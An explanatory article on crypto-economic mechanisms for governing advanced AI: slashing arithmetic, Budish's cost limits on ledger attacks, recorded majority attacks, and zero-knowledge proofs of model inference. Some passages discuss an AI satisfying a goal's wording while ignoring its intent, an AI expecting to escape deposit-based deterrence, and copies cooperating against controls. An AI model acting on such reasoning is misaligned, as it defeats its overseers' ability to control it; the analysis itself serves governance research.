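# Crypto-economic systems and the governance of advanced AI

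## What is a crypto-economic system, and why has it been linked to governing AI?

A crypto-economic system is a set of rules enforced through cryptography and money. Cryptography makes some kinds of cheating impossible and others easy to detect, while payments and penalties are meant to make the rest unprofitable. This lets people who do not trust one another keep a shared ledger without a bank or court in charge. Bitcoin, which has run since 2009, is the oldest large system of this kind. Ethereum, the second largest, also lets users run programs on its ledger. The study of such systems is called cryptoeconomics, which CoinDesk (2017), in *Ethereum Economics Gets Spotlight in Vitalik Buterin EDCON Keynote*, described as the union of cryptography and economics. Since 2016, researchers and developers have proposed using the same methods to govern advanced AI.

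"Crypto" has three senses in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a consortium of university researchers. It can mean the mathematics of securing and verifying data, the currencies built on that mathematics, or a cultural movement that values open access and distrusts intermediaries. A proposal to govern AI "with crypto" may therefore involve a mathematical proof and no currency, or it may depend entirely on a currency's value.

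### One payment, step by step

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob ten tokens, which are transferable units that exist only as entries in a shared record. Alice's software holds two linked numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. She writes the message "ten tokens from Alice to Bob" and uses the private key to compute a digital signature for it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but nobody without the private key can produce it. If someone changes the ten to a hundred, the signature no longer fits. A thief who copies Alice's private key can still sign as her, because a signature shows only which key was used, not who used it.

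Nothing so far prevents Alice from signing a second message that sends the same ten tokens to Carol. Both signatures would be valid. To prevent this double spending, everyone needs the same list of payments in the same order. That list is the ledger, or blockchain. Allen and colleagues compare it to a public bulletin board where people can add messages but nobody can remove them. Many computers keep copies and run a procedure, the consensus protocol, to agree on the order of the messages. The protocol must ensure that every viewer sees the same finished record and that every valid message eventually gets into it.

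Hashes link the blocks in the chain. A hash function turns any file, from one sentence to the full set of a model's weights, into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, that identifies it. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Each block of payments contains the hash of the block before it, so anyone who alters an old payment changes that block's hash and breaks the link to every later block.

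Hashes also make a cryptographic commitment possible. An AI developer could publish the hash of a model's weights today and keep the weights private. If an inspector sees the weights a year later, the inspector can recompute the hash and confirm that they are the same weights. (For short or guessable data the committing party mixes in a random number first, since an outsider could otherwise hash one guess after another until something matched.)

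A blockchain needs a rule for who adds the next block. Giving each computer one vote fails because one person can run ten thousand programs that each pose as a different person, a trick known as a Sybil attack. The two standard remedies tie influence to something that costs money. Under proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, operators race to solve a computational puzzle, and the winner adds a block and collects new tokens. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026), in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, explain that this protects old payments because the other participants accept the longest chain. To alter a payment, a forger has to solve the puzzle again for that block and every later one, faster than everyone else is extending the honest chain. In effect, the forger needs more than half of the network's computing power.

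Ethereum now uses proof of stake. Participants lock up a deposit, called a stake, to become validators, who propose and check new blocks. Influence grows with the size of the deposit, so splitting one deposit among a thousand false identities brings no extra influence. Validators earn fees and new tokens for their work, and they can lose part of their stake for proven misconduct, a penalty called slashing. The clearest example of such misconduct is signing two different blocks for the same place in the chain. Anyone can submit the two signatures, and because they need no interpretation, a program can check them and deduct the penalty without a hearing.

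Alice broadcasts her signed message, and a validator puts it in a block. Other validators check her signature and balance. Once enough of them have voted for the block, Bob has his ten tokens.

Alice could also have sent her tokens to a smart contract, a program that sits on the ledger and holds assets. Say that Bob is selling her the long random password to an archive, and that he has published the password's hash. The program's rule might be: pay Bob if he submits a password with this hash within seven days, otherwise return the tokens to Alice. Every validator runs the code and gets the same answer, and neither Alice nor Bob can call it off. (Since the ledger is public, everyone else now has the password too, which is a fair introduction to the limits of the technology.)

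The arrangement works because its condition is a calculation. If Alice had wanted payment to depend on the archive's quality, the contract would have needed an oracle, a service or procedure that reports facts from outside the blockchain, and someone would have had to be trusted. Allen and colleagues note that an oracle can establish that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it rained.

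A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts and makes decisions by vote. Each member's voting power is usually proportional to the number of tokens they hold.

### How large a deposit has to be

Slashing is the part of the design that people most often want to borrow for AI, so the arithmetic behind it deserves a closer look. Suppose that a participant can gain G by cheating, that others detect and prove the cheating with probability p, and that the system then takes a deposit D. Suppose also that the cheat keeps the gain even after detection, like a thief who has already moved the money abroad. With probability 1 − p the cheat ends up with G, and with probability p with G − D. The expected profit is

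(1 − p)G + p(G − D) = G − pD

which is negative only if

D > G/p.

The deterrence condition is that the deposit, multiplied by the chance of being caught, must exceed the gain from cheating. If cheating would gain someone $1 million and others catch nine cheats in ten, a deposit of slightly more than $1.1 million is enough. If they catch only one in ten, the deposit has to exceed $10 million.

The calculation so far assumes that the cheat keeps the money. If the system can recover the gain as well, the expected profit falls to (1 − p)G − pD, and the deposit need only exceed G(1 − p)/p. When p is 0.9, that is about $111,000, a tenth of the earlier figure. Recovery makes almost no difference when detection is poor, and the deposit must still exceed $9 million when p is 0.1.

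Honest participants have to lock up the deposit too. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, locking up $10 million costs its owner $500,000 a year, even if the system prevents nothing. Improving detection is usually cheaper than requiring a larger deposit. But where misconduct leaves no evidence, the chance of catching it, p, is zero, and no deposit is large enough to deter it. If the same deposit backs several promises, the gain from cheating, G, has to include everything its owner could take by breaking all of them at once.

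The formula also describes an attacker who weighs financial gains against financial losses. Ballandies and colleagues use similar reasoning for Bitcoin, which has no formal deposit. They argue that an attacker who rewrote the record would destroy confidence in the currency, and with it the value of the attacker's own coins, so honest mining pays better. This is a good argument about a miner who wants to get rich, but it applies much less to a government that wants Bitcoin to disappear, because that government would count the collapse as part of G.

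### Buterin's analogy of 2016

The link to AI goes back to the summer of 2016. In June, a thief exploited a bug to drain The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. In early July, while the community was still arguing about whether to reverse the theft, Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, published an essay entitled *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, later reprinted in his collection *Proof of Stake*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Buterin had noticed that people from that field were getting involved in cryptoeconomics. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had suggested researching blockchains as a way to solve global coordination problems.

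Buterin claimed that both groups were working on the same problem of how to regulate a complex and clever system with a simple one that is hard to change afterwards. When an AI researcher writes down a goal, a superintelligent system satisfies the wording and ignores the intention. If told to cure cancer, it might decide that the surest method is to kill everyone who could get it. Protocol designers face this problem too when they write rules for validators, because people with money at stake look for anything the rules don't forbid. The DAO's code allowed a function to be used in a way its programmers had not intended. Buterin illustrated the difference between the fields with IQ figures that he clearly did not mean as measurements. He wrote that AI safety is about agents with an IQ of 150 controlling agents with an IQ of 6,000, while in cryptoeconomics an IQ of 5 has to control an IQ of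 150.

One practical lesson he drew from this was to give a group of curators enough power to rescue a DAO from an attack but too little to loot it, which he compared to research on AI systems that humans can safely interrupt. Another was to build in delays, since a rescue of The DAO's funds was possible only because its rules imposed a long wait before anyone could withdraw money. He suggested using formal verification, in which one program proves facts about another, for limited guarantees, such as that nobody can take a certain action in less than seven days. He also recommended that separate teams build the same component independently, so that one team's mistake does not spread through the whole system.

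The comparison is persuasive as a description of a shared difficulty. Anyone who has to specify good behaviour in advance, for an agent that will search the specification for gaps, can learn from a field where such gaps cost money within days. The comparison is a much weaker reason to expect crypto-economic methods to control an advanced AI, because a blockchain's simple rules work on validators for reasons that have little to do with simplicity.

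Validators are numerous and compete with each other, so if some of them sign a false block, others gain by refusing to build on it. They also want money, so the threat of losing it influences them. These conditions may not hold for an advanced AI. There might be only one such system, or a million copies of it, which would tend to make the same mistakes and might find it easy to cooperate. It might value money only as a means to some other goal, and a deposit does not deter an agent that expects to be beyond the reach of whoever holds it soon. Validators also have a narrow job, which is to sign blocks or decline to sign them, and the worst things they can do in that job leave signed evidence, whereas an AI system with internet access can do many things that nobody has listed.

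The DAO affair ended when most of Ethereum's community agreed to run an altered version of the ledger in which the contributors got their money back, while a minority kept the original going as Ethereum Classic. Ballandies and colleagues conclude that a ledger's permanence comes from the community that maintains it as much as from the code. The dumb system did not have to stop the thief alone, because people roughly as clever as the thief stepped in when its rules failed. In ordinary times too, protocol designers are as capable as their attackers and can repair a design after each failure. People would lose this advantage against an AI far more capable than themselves.

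Some of the lessons still apply despite the objection. A compulsory delay or a limit on powers restrains any agent that cannot break the code, whatever the agent wants, though people might not be able to understand a superintelligent system's plan within the seven days. The incentives suit the humans involved better than the machines, because AI companies are rivals and want money. But there are few of these companies, and the prize they are competing for may be worth more than any deposit they could post. Most of the later proposals target AI companies, the companies that rent out computing power, and states.

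### Defensive acceleration and the problem of short timelines

Seven years later, Buterin set out a broader programme in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a reply to a manifesto in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had argued for faster technological progress in almost every area. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but made an exception for AI, which he regards as a new kind of mind that could overtake humanity. He fears that a superintelligent system could kill everyone, or that a very small group could use AI to run a country, or the world, without needing anyone else's cooperation. If surveillance and armies needed few people, a dictator would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

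The second fear explains why he proposed d/acc rather than simply asking governments to take control. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. The idea is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without needing a central authority, such as air filters and rapid vaccines against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and better tools for judging information. In Buterin (2025), *d/acc*, a progress report, he argued that free and decentralized societies do well where defence is easy, but that easy attack is likely to lead to a period of war followed by the rule of the strongest.

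Buterin readily admits that little of this has to do with blockchains. He thinks crypto contributes a community that likes to try things early, security techniques that are needed for wallets but could be used more widely, and, most importantly, ways to fund unprofitable work that benefits everyone.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said the world could build all these defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but it may have only three years until artificial general intelligence and three more until superintelligence. In that case, they argued, accelerating the good technologies is not enough, and governments also have to slow the dangerous ones through regulation that will upset powerful people. Buterin conceded that his first essay contained no specific strategy for this, only a vague appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

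His examples from 2023 support the critics, perhaps more than he noticed. He cited smog and the ozone layer as problems that one generation of technology caused and deliberate effort in the next fixed. People had decades to notice and respond to both, but they might have no such time if a superintelligent system went wrong.

In 2025 he proposed two stopgaps. The milder one is legal liability for the harm that an AI system does, placed first on users, then on the companies that run and build the systems, and possibly also on the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. In case liability proved too weak, he also favoured having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, for example with chips that stop unless several international bodies sign a weekly permission. He distrusted ordinary regulation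 because legislators tend to write it for the technology of the time and usually exempt the military, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster. He expected any pause to be temporary, because he estimated that a laptop can do what a supercomputer did about five years earlier.

This proposal is in some tension with the rest of his programme because it creates a central point of control, which he wants to avoid. The best he can do is divide that control among several signatories and apply it to everyone equally. The compromise seems reasonable if advanced AI is likely to arrive soon, and it also suggests that decentralized defence alone could not deal with that situation.

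### What a blockchain adds to a signed public log

Proposals based on these ideas use crypto-economic systems for one of three purposes: coordination, verification or funding. Coordination means getting developers or states to bind themselves to a common rule when each would prefer to go slower if the others did too. Verification means showing outsiders what a developer has trained or run without handing over the model, using either zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that a statement is true, or protected areas inside processors. Funding is mainly for safety research that helps everyone but that no single company has much reason to pay for.

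Much of this can be done without a blockchain, using a signed public log. One operator accepts entries, adds them to a list, and regularly publishes a signed hash of the whole list. If the operator later deletes an entry or shows different lists to different people, anyone who compares two signed versions can prove it. The web already relies on such logs. In certificate transparency, public logs list the certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites, so a site's owner can discover a certificate wrongly issued in the site's name. Allen and colleagues cite certificate transparency as a relative of the blockchain. A log of this kind would be enough for an AI developer that wants to put the hash of a model's weights on record as of a certain date.

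A blockchain adds three things to an ordinary signed log. First, it has no single operator. The keeper of an ordinary log can be caught after tampering with it, but can still refuse an entry, go out of business or obey a court order. The United States and China seem unlikely to agree on one company to keep the record of their AI commitments, but a ledger that neither of them runs might suit both. Second, a blockchain can make payments automatically. A signed log can contain proof that someone broke a promise, but a person then has to act on it, whereas a smart contract can hold the deposit and pay it out on the same proof. Third, a blockchain can resist censorship, which Allen and colleagues define as a user's ability to get any valid transaction onto the ledger in good time, even when some of the validators want to keep it out. Both whistleblowers and criminals might value that.

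These additions create a lot of overhead because every validator repeats every computation. Anything as heavy as running a large model has to happen elsewhere, with only the result recorded on the ledger. Everything on an ordinary blockchain is also public unless its designers add further cryptography. If the parties trust one operator and don't need money to change hands automatically, a signed log does the same job with far less overhead.

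Neither kind of record shows whether an entry is true. Allen and colleagues give an example from photography. Some cameras attach a signature to each picture to show where it came from, and several projects store those signatures on a blockchain. If someone uses such a camera to photograph an AI-generated image on a good monitor, the picture will be properly signed and permanently recorded even though the event it shows never happened. Either kind of record would also preserve a false statement about how a company trained its model.

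### How far the field has got

In the current version of their survey, published in August 2026, Allen and colleagues conclude that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". They are most positive about zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware, which can make it harder to tamper with an AI system's results. They report that decentralized governance has seen no real adoption in the mainstream AI community. Large AI developers have experimented with asking the public how models should behave, but a company can do that with an ordinary website, and Allen and colleagues say it is incorrect to describe this as a problem that blockchains solve. They consider governance in the strict sense, where a smart contract enforces the community's decision on the developer, to be coherent as a long-term vision but technically premature. They also complain that builders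 of decentralized AI keep showing that something can be done but seldom measure whether it is cheaper or better than the centralized version.

The survey comes from people with a stake in the subject. It credits the industry and foundation partners of IC3 with making the work possible, and IC3 invites companies to sponsor its research. One of the two editors, Ari Juels, is also Chief Scientist at Chainlink Labs, a company whose main product is oracles for smart contracts, and several authors work for blockchain firms such as Ava Labs, Offchain Labs and Flashbots. Those interests would encourage optimism, which makes the sceptical findings easier to believe. The favourable ones call for more care, partly because the survey counts protected processors as "crypto" even when no blockchain is involved. Nvidia sells such processors to cloud companies that have no interest in tokens, and when the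 processors work well, it is mostly because of hardware engineering.

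## How much would it cost to corrupt the ledger itself?

A public ledger has no operator to bribe or sue, but its contents depend on whoever controls most of the computing power or stake behind it. An attacker who gains enough of either can delete recent entries or keep new ones out. The share required depends on the kind of ledger.

### What a third, a half or two thirds can do

An attacker with more than half of Bitcoin's computing power can build a chain faster than the honest miners can. Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, describes the classic use of this power in *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024). The attacker sends coins to an exchange and waits for the exchange to hand over dollars. Meanwhile, the attacker secretly builds a chain in which the same coins went to another of its accounts. When it publishes that chain, the payment to the exchange vanishes, and the attacker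 has both the dollars and the coins. The attacker can also censor people by refusing to build on any block that contains their transactions.

Smaller groups can cheat too, but less seriously. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that colluding miners can earn more than their fair share of the rewards by holding back blocks they have found, so that other miners waste effort on a chain that is about to lose.

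In Ethereum, by contrast, validators with two thirds of the stake must sign a block before it becomes final. An attacker with more than a third can halt the ledger by refusing to sign. It can also try to get two conflicting blocks finalized by signing both while the honest validators are split between them. With more than half, it can outvote the others on which recent blocks to build on, and so keep transactions out. With two thirds, it can finalize blocks alone. According to Ethereum's own documentation, which Budish quotes, such an attacker could spend coins, rewind the record and spend them again.

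Even an attacker with all of the stake cannot forge another person's signature, so it cannot spend other people's tokens or make a developer appear to have signed a promise. It can only change which signed messages appear in the record, and in what order. But the order may be most of what makes an AI commitment valuable. A developer that publishes the hash of one model's weights on Monday and gains control of the ledger on Tuesday could replace Monday's entry with the hash of a different model. Anyone who kept a copy of the original entry could prove that the developer had signed both, but the ledger would no longer show which came first.

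### Budish's limit

Budish's main question is how much a ledger has to pay its miners to keep such an attacker away. Anyone can mine, so people keep adding machines until the rewards only just cover the costs. If N machines are running, each costs c per block, and the winner of each block receives p, then

N × c = p.

An attacker needs more computing power than all the honest miners together. Say it has A times as much, and the attack lasts for t blocks. The attack then costs A × t × N × c, which equals A × t × p. If success is worth V, the attack loses money only when

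p > V/(A × t).

The payment that miners receive every ten minutes therefore has to be large relative to the entire one-off gain from an attack.

In Budish's main example, the attacker makes fraudulent payments for an hour, then waits another hour for the recipients to release what it bought. The cheapest way to do this is with 1.43 times the honest computing power, or 59 per cent of the total, and the attack takes 14 blocks on average. A × t is then 20, so miners must receive 5 per cent of V, the value of the attack, per block. Deterring an attack worth $1 billion costs $50 million per block, which is $2.6 trillion a year or about $25,000 per transaction. Deterring one worth $40 billion would cost all of the world's GDP. In recent years Bitcoin's miners have received about $250,000 per block, which by the same formula deters attacks worth up to $5 million.

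Budish compares this with protecting a bank. A normal bank employs a few guards and otherwise relies on the police and the courts, and the same police can protect a thousand banks. Bitcoin is like a bank that must always pay for enough guards to defeat any robber without outside help, and the cost of those guards grows in proportion to the value in the vault.

The true cost may be lower still, because the attacker collects the rewards for the blocks in its replacement chain. Budish proves that these rewards cover the whole cost if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the puzzle does not get harder during the attack, and the currency keeps its price. He regards this as a benchmark and doesn't expect it to hold in practice. *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) adds transaction fees to the calculation, and in their model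 an existing miner can make a small profit from attacking.

Bitcoin protects more than $5 million, and when Budish wrote in 2024 nobody had carried out a majority attack on it. He thinks this is because mining now requires specialized chips that are useless for almost anything else. He values this equipment at about $12.5 billion. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, the attacker's chips would become worthless, and counting that loss makes security about 2,500 times cheaper. Deterring a $100 billion attack would then cost a little over $100 billion a year, which is still a lot but no longer absurd.

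This protection is a weak foundation for a treaty because it works only if an attack also ruins the currency for its honest users. A saboteur could profit from the ruin by betting against Bitcoin beforehand in the futures market. In April 2024, contracts worth about $24 billion were open in that market on the main crypto exchanges.

The threat of collapse also has less effect on small miners, as *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) points out, so spreading mining among many people makes each of them cheaper to bribe. Suppose a miner has $1.25 million of equipment, a ten-thousandth of Budish's total, and joining an attack would raise the attack's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. The miner's expected loss from joining is then only $1,250, and a slightly larger bribe should be enough.

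### Attacks that have happened

Smaller chains have repeatedly suffered majority attacks. The cases Budish compiled from press reports and other public sources all involve proof-of-work offshoots of Bitcoin or Ethereum.

| Chain | Date | Reported theft | Longest stretch rewritten | Value of all coins the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold | 16 May 2018 | $18.6 million | 22 blocks, about 4 hours | $1.0 billion |
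| Ethereum Classic | 5 January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 blocks, about 30 minutes | $560 million |
| Bitcoin Gold | 23 January 2020 | $72,000 | 16 blocks, under 3 hours | $190 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 blocks, about 13 hours | $860 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 blocks, about 15 hours | $840 million |
| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | unknown | 7,000 blocks, about a day | $760 million |
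| Bitcoin SV | 24 June 2021 | unknown | unknown | $2.4 billion |
| Bitcoin SV | 3 August 2021 | unknown | unknown | $2.7 billion |

The last column casts some doubt on the idea that the prospect of a currency's collapse deters attackers. Ethereum Classic lost only about 12 per cent of its value between the eve of the first attack in August 2020 and the eve of the third. Bitcoin SV was worth more before its second attack than before its first. This is weak evidence, because prices move for many reasons, but it gives no sign that an attack reliably destroys a currency.

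Small chains are easy targets partly because an attacker doesn't need to own any equipment. *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019) notes that a malicious mining pool can rent computing power for a few hours, and a renter has no capital to lose. A new ledger built for AI agreements would start out much closer to Bitcoin Gold's position than to Bitcoin's. Its designers would do better to put their records on one of the largest existing chains, or to use a ledger whose keepers are known.

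### Whether slashing solves the problem

Replacing machines with deposits is not enough for proof of stake to escape Budish's limit. In *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain*, Gans and Gandal (2019) found that a sustainable network costs the same under proof of stake as under proof of work, except that the cost of proof of stake is money its owners cannot use. The more important difference is that the ledger can destroy a deposit but not a machine.

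On a ledger like Ethereum, a block needs signatures from two thirds of the stake to become final. If two conflicting blocks both become final, at least a third of the stake must have signed both. Those signatures identify the cheaters, so the protocol can slash their deposits and leave everyone else's alone. An attack would then cost the attacker a large part of their capital even if the currency kept its price.

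Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, worked out when this is possible. They call a ledger "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if everyone who makes it confirm conflicting records loses resources as a result, while honest participants lose nothing. They prove that a proof-of-stake ledger with slashing can achieve this under three assumptions:

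- Messages always arrive within some maximum time that is known in advance. During an attack this can be days or weeks, and people may use channels outside the network, such as the telephone.
- Every honest participant with a stake is active at all times.
- The attacker controls less than two thirds of the stake.

They also prove that the guarantee fails without these conditions. Suppose first that message delays have no known limit, and that three groups hold equal stakes, one of them dishonest. The dishonest group communicates separately with each honest group while delays stop the honest groups' messages from reaching each other. Each honest group eventually has to proceed without the other, so they confirm conflicting transactions. By the time they can compare records, the dishonest group has sold its stake and left. An attacker with a third of the resources can therefore escape punishment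 under any protocol, even one that allows honest participants to be harmed too.

Now suppose that messages arrive on time but honest participants may go offline. Two groups of equal size each build a record, and one keeps its record secret until later. A newcomer then sees two equally plausible histories and cannot tell which group was honest. Any rule that punished the guilty group would punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed. No protocol, including Bitcoin, can therefore meet the standard in this setting against an attacker with half of the resources.

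The two-thirds limit exists because an attacker that large can confirm the withdrawal of its own deposit before it lets anyone confirm the evidence against it. Smaller attackers would do something similar if they could withdraw quickly, so Ethereum makes validators wait before they get their deposits back.

The positive result improves on the threat of collapse, but its limits matter here. Budish and colleagues prove it only for their own protocol, which resembles Ethereum but adds a stage of voting so that the evidence spreads in time. The result covers conflicting records but not halts. Their measure of cost also excludes anything the attacker gains outside the ledger.

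Halting the ledger is much cheaper than rewriting it, because a validator that stops signing may simply have lost its internet connection. Ethereum does penalize inactive validators, but slowly. By Budish's calculation, halting it costs 0.09 per cent of the honest stake for one day, 4.68 per cent for a week and 20.53 per cent for two weeks. Requiring more signatures wouldn't solve the problem, because it would make halting easier. If a block needed signatures from 90 per cent of the stake, slashing could in principle deter attackers with up to 90 per cent, but anyone with more than 10 per cent could stop the ledger, and a one-day halt would cost just 0.02 per cent.

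### The size of the stake and who controls it

Ethereum's stake consists of its own currency, ether, so its dollar value changes with the market. Budish puts the peak value of all ether, up to mid-2024, at about $500 billion, and only part of that was staked. Suppose that honest validators have staked $100 billion. An outsider would have to stake another $50 billion to hold a third of the total, or $200 billion to hold two thirds, and buying that much ether would push the price up. Rewriting final blocks would expose at least $50 billion of the attacker's stake to slashing. Halting the ledger would cost about $90 million in penalties for a day, or about $4.7 billion for a week.

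These sums assume that the attacker buys its stake, but it may be able to use other people's stake instead. Anyone can read the size of each deposit on the ledger, but counting deposits doesn't show who controls the validators. The ledger lists keys and not their owners, so a thousand validators may belong to one company. Exchanges and pooled staking services also run validators with their customers' money. A government could order such a company to sign or stop signing, or hackers could steal its keys. Slashing would then destroy the customers' deposits and cost the attacker nothing.

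Bitcoin miners often join pools to share their rewards, which can concentrate control of the network. In mid-2014 a single pool, GHash.IO, held more than 51 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power for a day, according to *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain*. Gans and Halaburda expect majority attacks to make concentration worse, because the attacker drives small miners out of business by discarding their blocks.

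### When the prize is an AI agreement

Budish's V is a sum of money that a thief could steal. A state or a leading laboratory that wanted to escape an AI agreement might want a military advantage or a year's lead over its rivals, and might value either more than any deposit on the ledger. Even the $50 billion in the example is only a sixth of what Budish says the United States spends each year on police, prisons and courts. Budish and colleagues list an unfriendly nation-state among the possible attackers, but their measure of cost leaves out a state that wants something outside the ledger.

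Someone who wants to break an AI agreement would usually find it easier to train the forbidden model in an undeclared data centre, or to file a false report, than to corrupt the ledger. Attacking the ledger makes more sense when true evidence already exists and someone is about to record it.

Timing matters most in that situation. Suppose a smart contract returns a developer's deposit unless an inspector files a complaint within seven days. The developer can recover the deposit by keeping the complaint off the ledger for a week, without rewriting any records. If it does so by halting the ledger, it leaves no proof of wrongdoing. Allen and colleagues write that blockchains resist censorship "in principle" when an attacker controls some of the validators, and the qualification matters for this kind of attack. A safer contract would keep the deposit locked until the inspector approved its release,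 so the developer would gain nothing by blocking the inspector's messages. But the inspector could then hold the money hostage, so the contract would also need a way to replace an inspector who refused to act.

### Noticing an attack and abandoning the chain

One reply is that an attack on a major ledger would itself serve as a warning, because thousands of computers hold copies of the old record. On a ledger like Ethereum, conflicting signatures would also identify the keys used to cheat. The other parties to an AI agreement could treat the attack as a violation and respond by imposing sanctions or ending their own restraint. Depending on such a response is much less of a problem for states, which always expected to need diplomacy, than for a currency meant to work without governments.

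But a warning is less useful if nobody knows who it is about, and a government could deny owning the keys. A halt may look like a technical failure for some time. Gans and Halaburda add that an attacker could attack in short bursts that even honest participants might fail to notice.

The community can also abandon the corrupted chain. Its members agree on the last honest block, continue from there, and cancel the attacker's coins. Ethereum's documentation describes this and the enormous cost of acquiring the stake as the only two real defences against an attacker who holds two thirds of it. Ethereum's community made a comparable choice after the theft from The DAO.

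Budish accepts that this might work but objects that it replaces the anonymous system with a particular group of trusted people, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary. He adds that recovery on Bitcoin might require changing the puzzle that miners solve, which would make the honest miners' chips useless along with the attacker's. The ledger might then run on general-purpose machines, which would make the next attack much cheaper. He also asks what would happen if a large bank and the Bitcoin community disagreed about who owned billions of dollars.

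That last objection is the most serious for AI. If the United States and China disagreed about which version of the record was genuine, each could continue with the one that suited it, and no vote of Ethereum's users would bind either. Recovery should work fairly well for a list of hashes, since everyone can restore the same list from old copies, but it works badly for a deadline that has passed or a deposit its owner has already converted to dollars.

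States could avoid part of the problem by keeping the ledger themselves. Budish's criticism applies to ledgers that anyone can join anonymously, and he does not object to a shared database run by known institutions. Under the standard rules for such systems, a ledger with ten members still works if three of them cheat or fail. Nobody could buy a majority, and every false signature could be traced to a government. However, any four members could stop the ledger by refusing to sign, so if the ten belonged to two rival blocs of five, either bloc could halt it.

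## Can a developer prove what it trained or ran without revealing it?

Suppose that nobody can corrupt the ledger. A developer can still write something false in it, so a regulator would want to check claims like these:

- A particular model produced a particular output.
- A safety evaluation's score belongs to the weights the developer has deployed.
- A training run used the declared data.
- The run used no more than the declared amount of computing power.

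The simplest check is for an inspector to repeat the work using the developer's weights and data. Developers resist this because anyone who copies the weights has the product. Zero-knowledge proofs and protected hardware could both let an inspector check the work without seeing the weights or data. The proofs rely on mathematics but are very slow. The hardware is fast, but the inspector has to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the building.

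### How to prove that a model gave an answer

The developer first commits to the weights. A plain hash would fix them, but a proof needs a commitment that the developer can later open at a few chosen points without showing the rest. This takes a while and has to happen only once per model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put it at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on one graphics processor. (Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.)

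Software then rewrites the model as a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, is easy to express this way. Functions such as exponentials are harder to express, so designers list their valid input-output pairs in a table, and the developer proves that every pair it used appears there.

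The developer runs the circuit and commits to the intermediate results. Showing all of them to the checker would reveal too much and take too long to check, so many recent systems use a shortcut called the sumcheck protocol. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, and the protocol reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one point. Say the developer claims that

Σ f(x₁, …, xₙ) = v,

where each x is 0 or 1, so the sum has 2ⁿ terms, and f is a polynomial built from the committed numbers. The developer leaves x₁ open, adds up the terms over all the other variables, and sends the result as a polynomial g₁(t). The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v and picks a random number r₁. The developer now has to prove that g₁(r₁) is the correct sum when x₁ = r₁, which has half as many terms. After n rounds only the single value f(r₁, …, rₙ) remains, and the developer opens the commitments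 to prove it.

A developer who lies about v has to send a false polynomial, because the true one would fail the first check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the lie survives a round with probability at most d/p, where p is the prime. Over all n rounds, the probability is at most nd/p. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so if d is 2 and p is about 2²⁵⁵, the lie succeeds with probability at most about one in 10⁷⁵.

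In practice, the software derives the random numbers by hashing everything the developer has sent so far, so nobody has to send these numbers. Another step masks the developer's messages with random values, which makes the proof zero-knowledge.

The checker needs only the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof. In a test reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), checking a proof for the seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B took 2.36 seconds.

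### What the proofs cost

*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newest proof systems for small models, built by the company ICME Labs. The system proved a run of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in about 38 seconds on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Seven months earlier, *ZKTorch* (2025) had reported 599 seconds for GPT-2, itself a sixfold improvement on an older system. The comparison is rough because the tests may have used prompts of different lengths, but proofs for small models are clearly getting faster.

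*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the reported costs of many systems. Two other papers tested large models, but only in part. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) tried a 70-billion-parameter model but proved only a sample of the computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) adapted DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and timed some of its components.

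| System | Model | Part covered by the proof | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | GPT-2, 125 million parameters | one run | 38 seconds | not given |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | one run | 388 seconds | 183 kB |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | one run over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | under 200 kB |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 pieces of one run | 1,259 seconds | 4.34 MiB |
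| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | one matrix multiplication | 204,138 seconds | 32–36 kB |

A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so the 13-billion-parameter model needs about 5.3 × 10¹³ operations to read 2,048 tokens. The processor used for the proof, an Nvidia A100, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, it would run the model in about a third of a second, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

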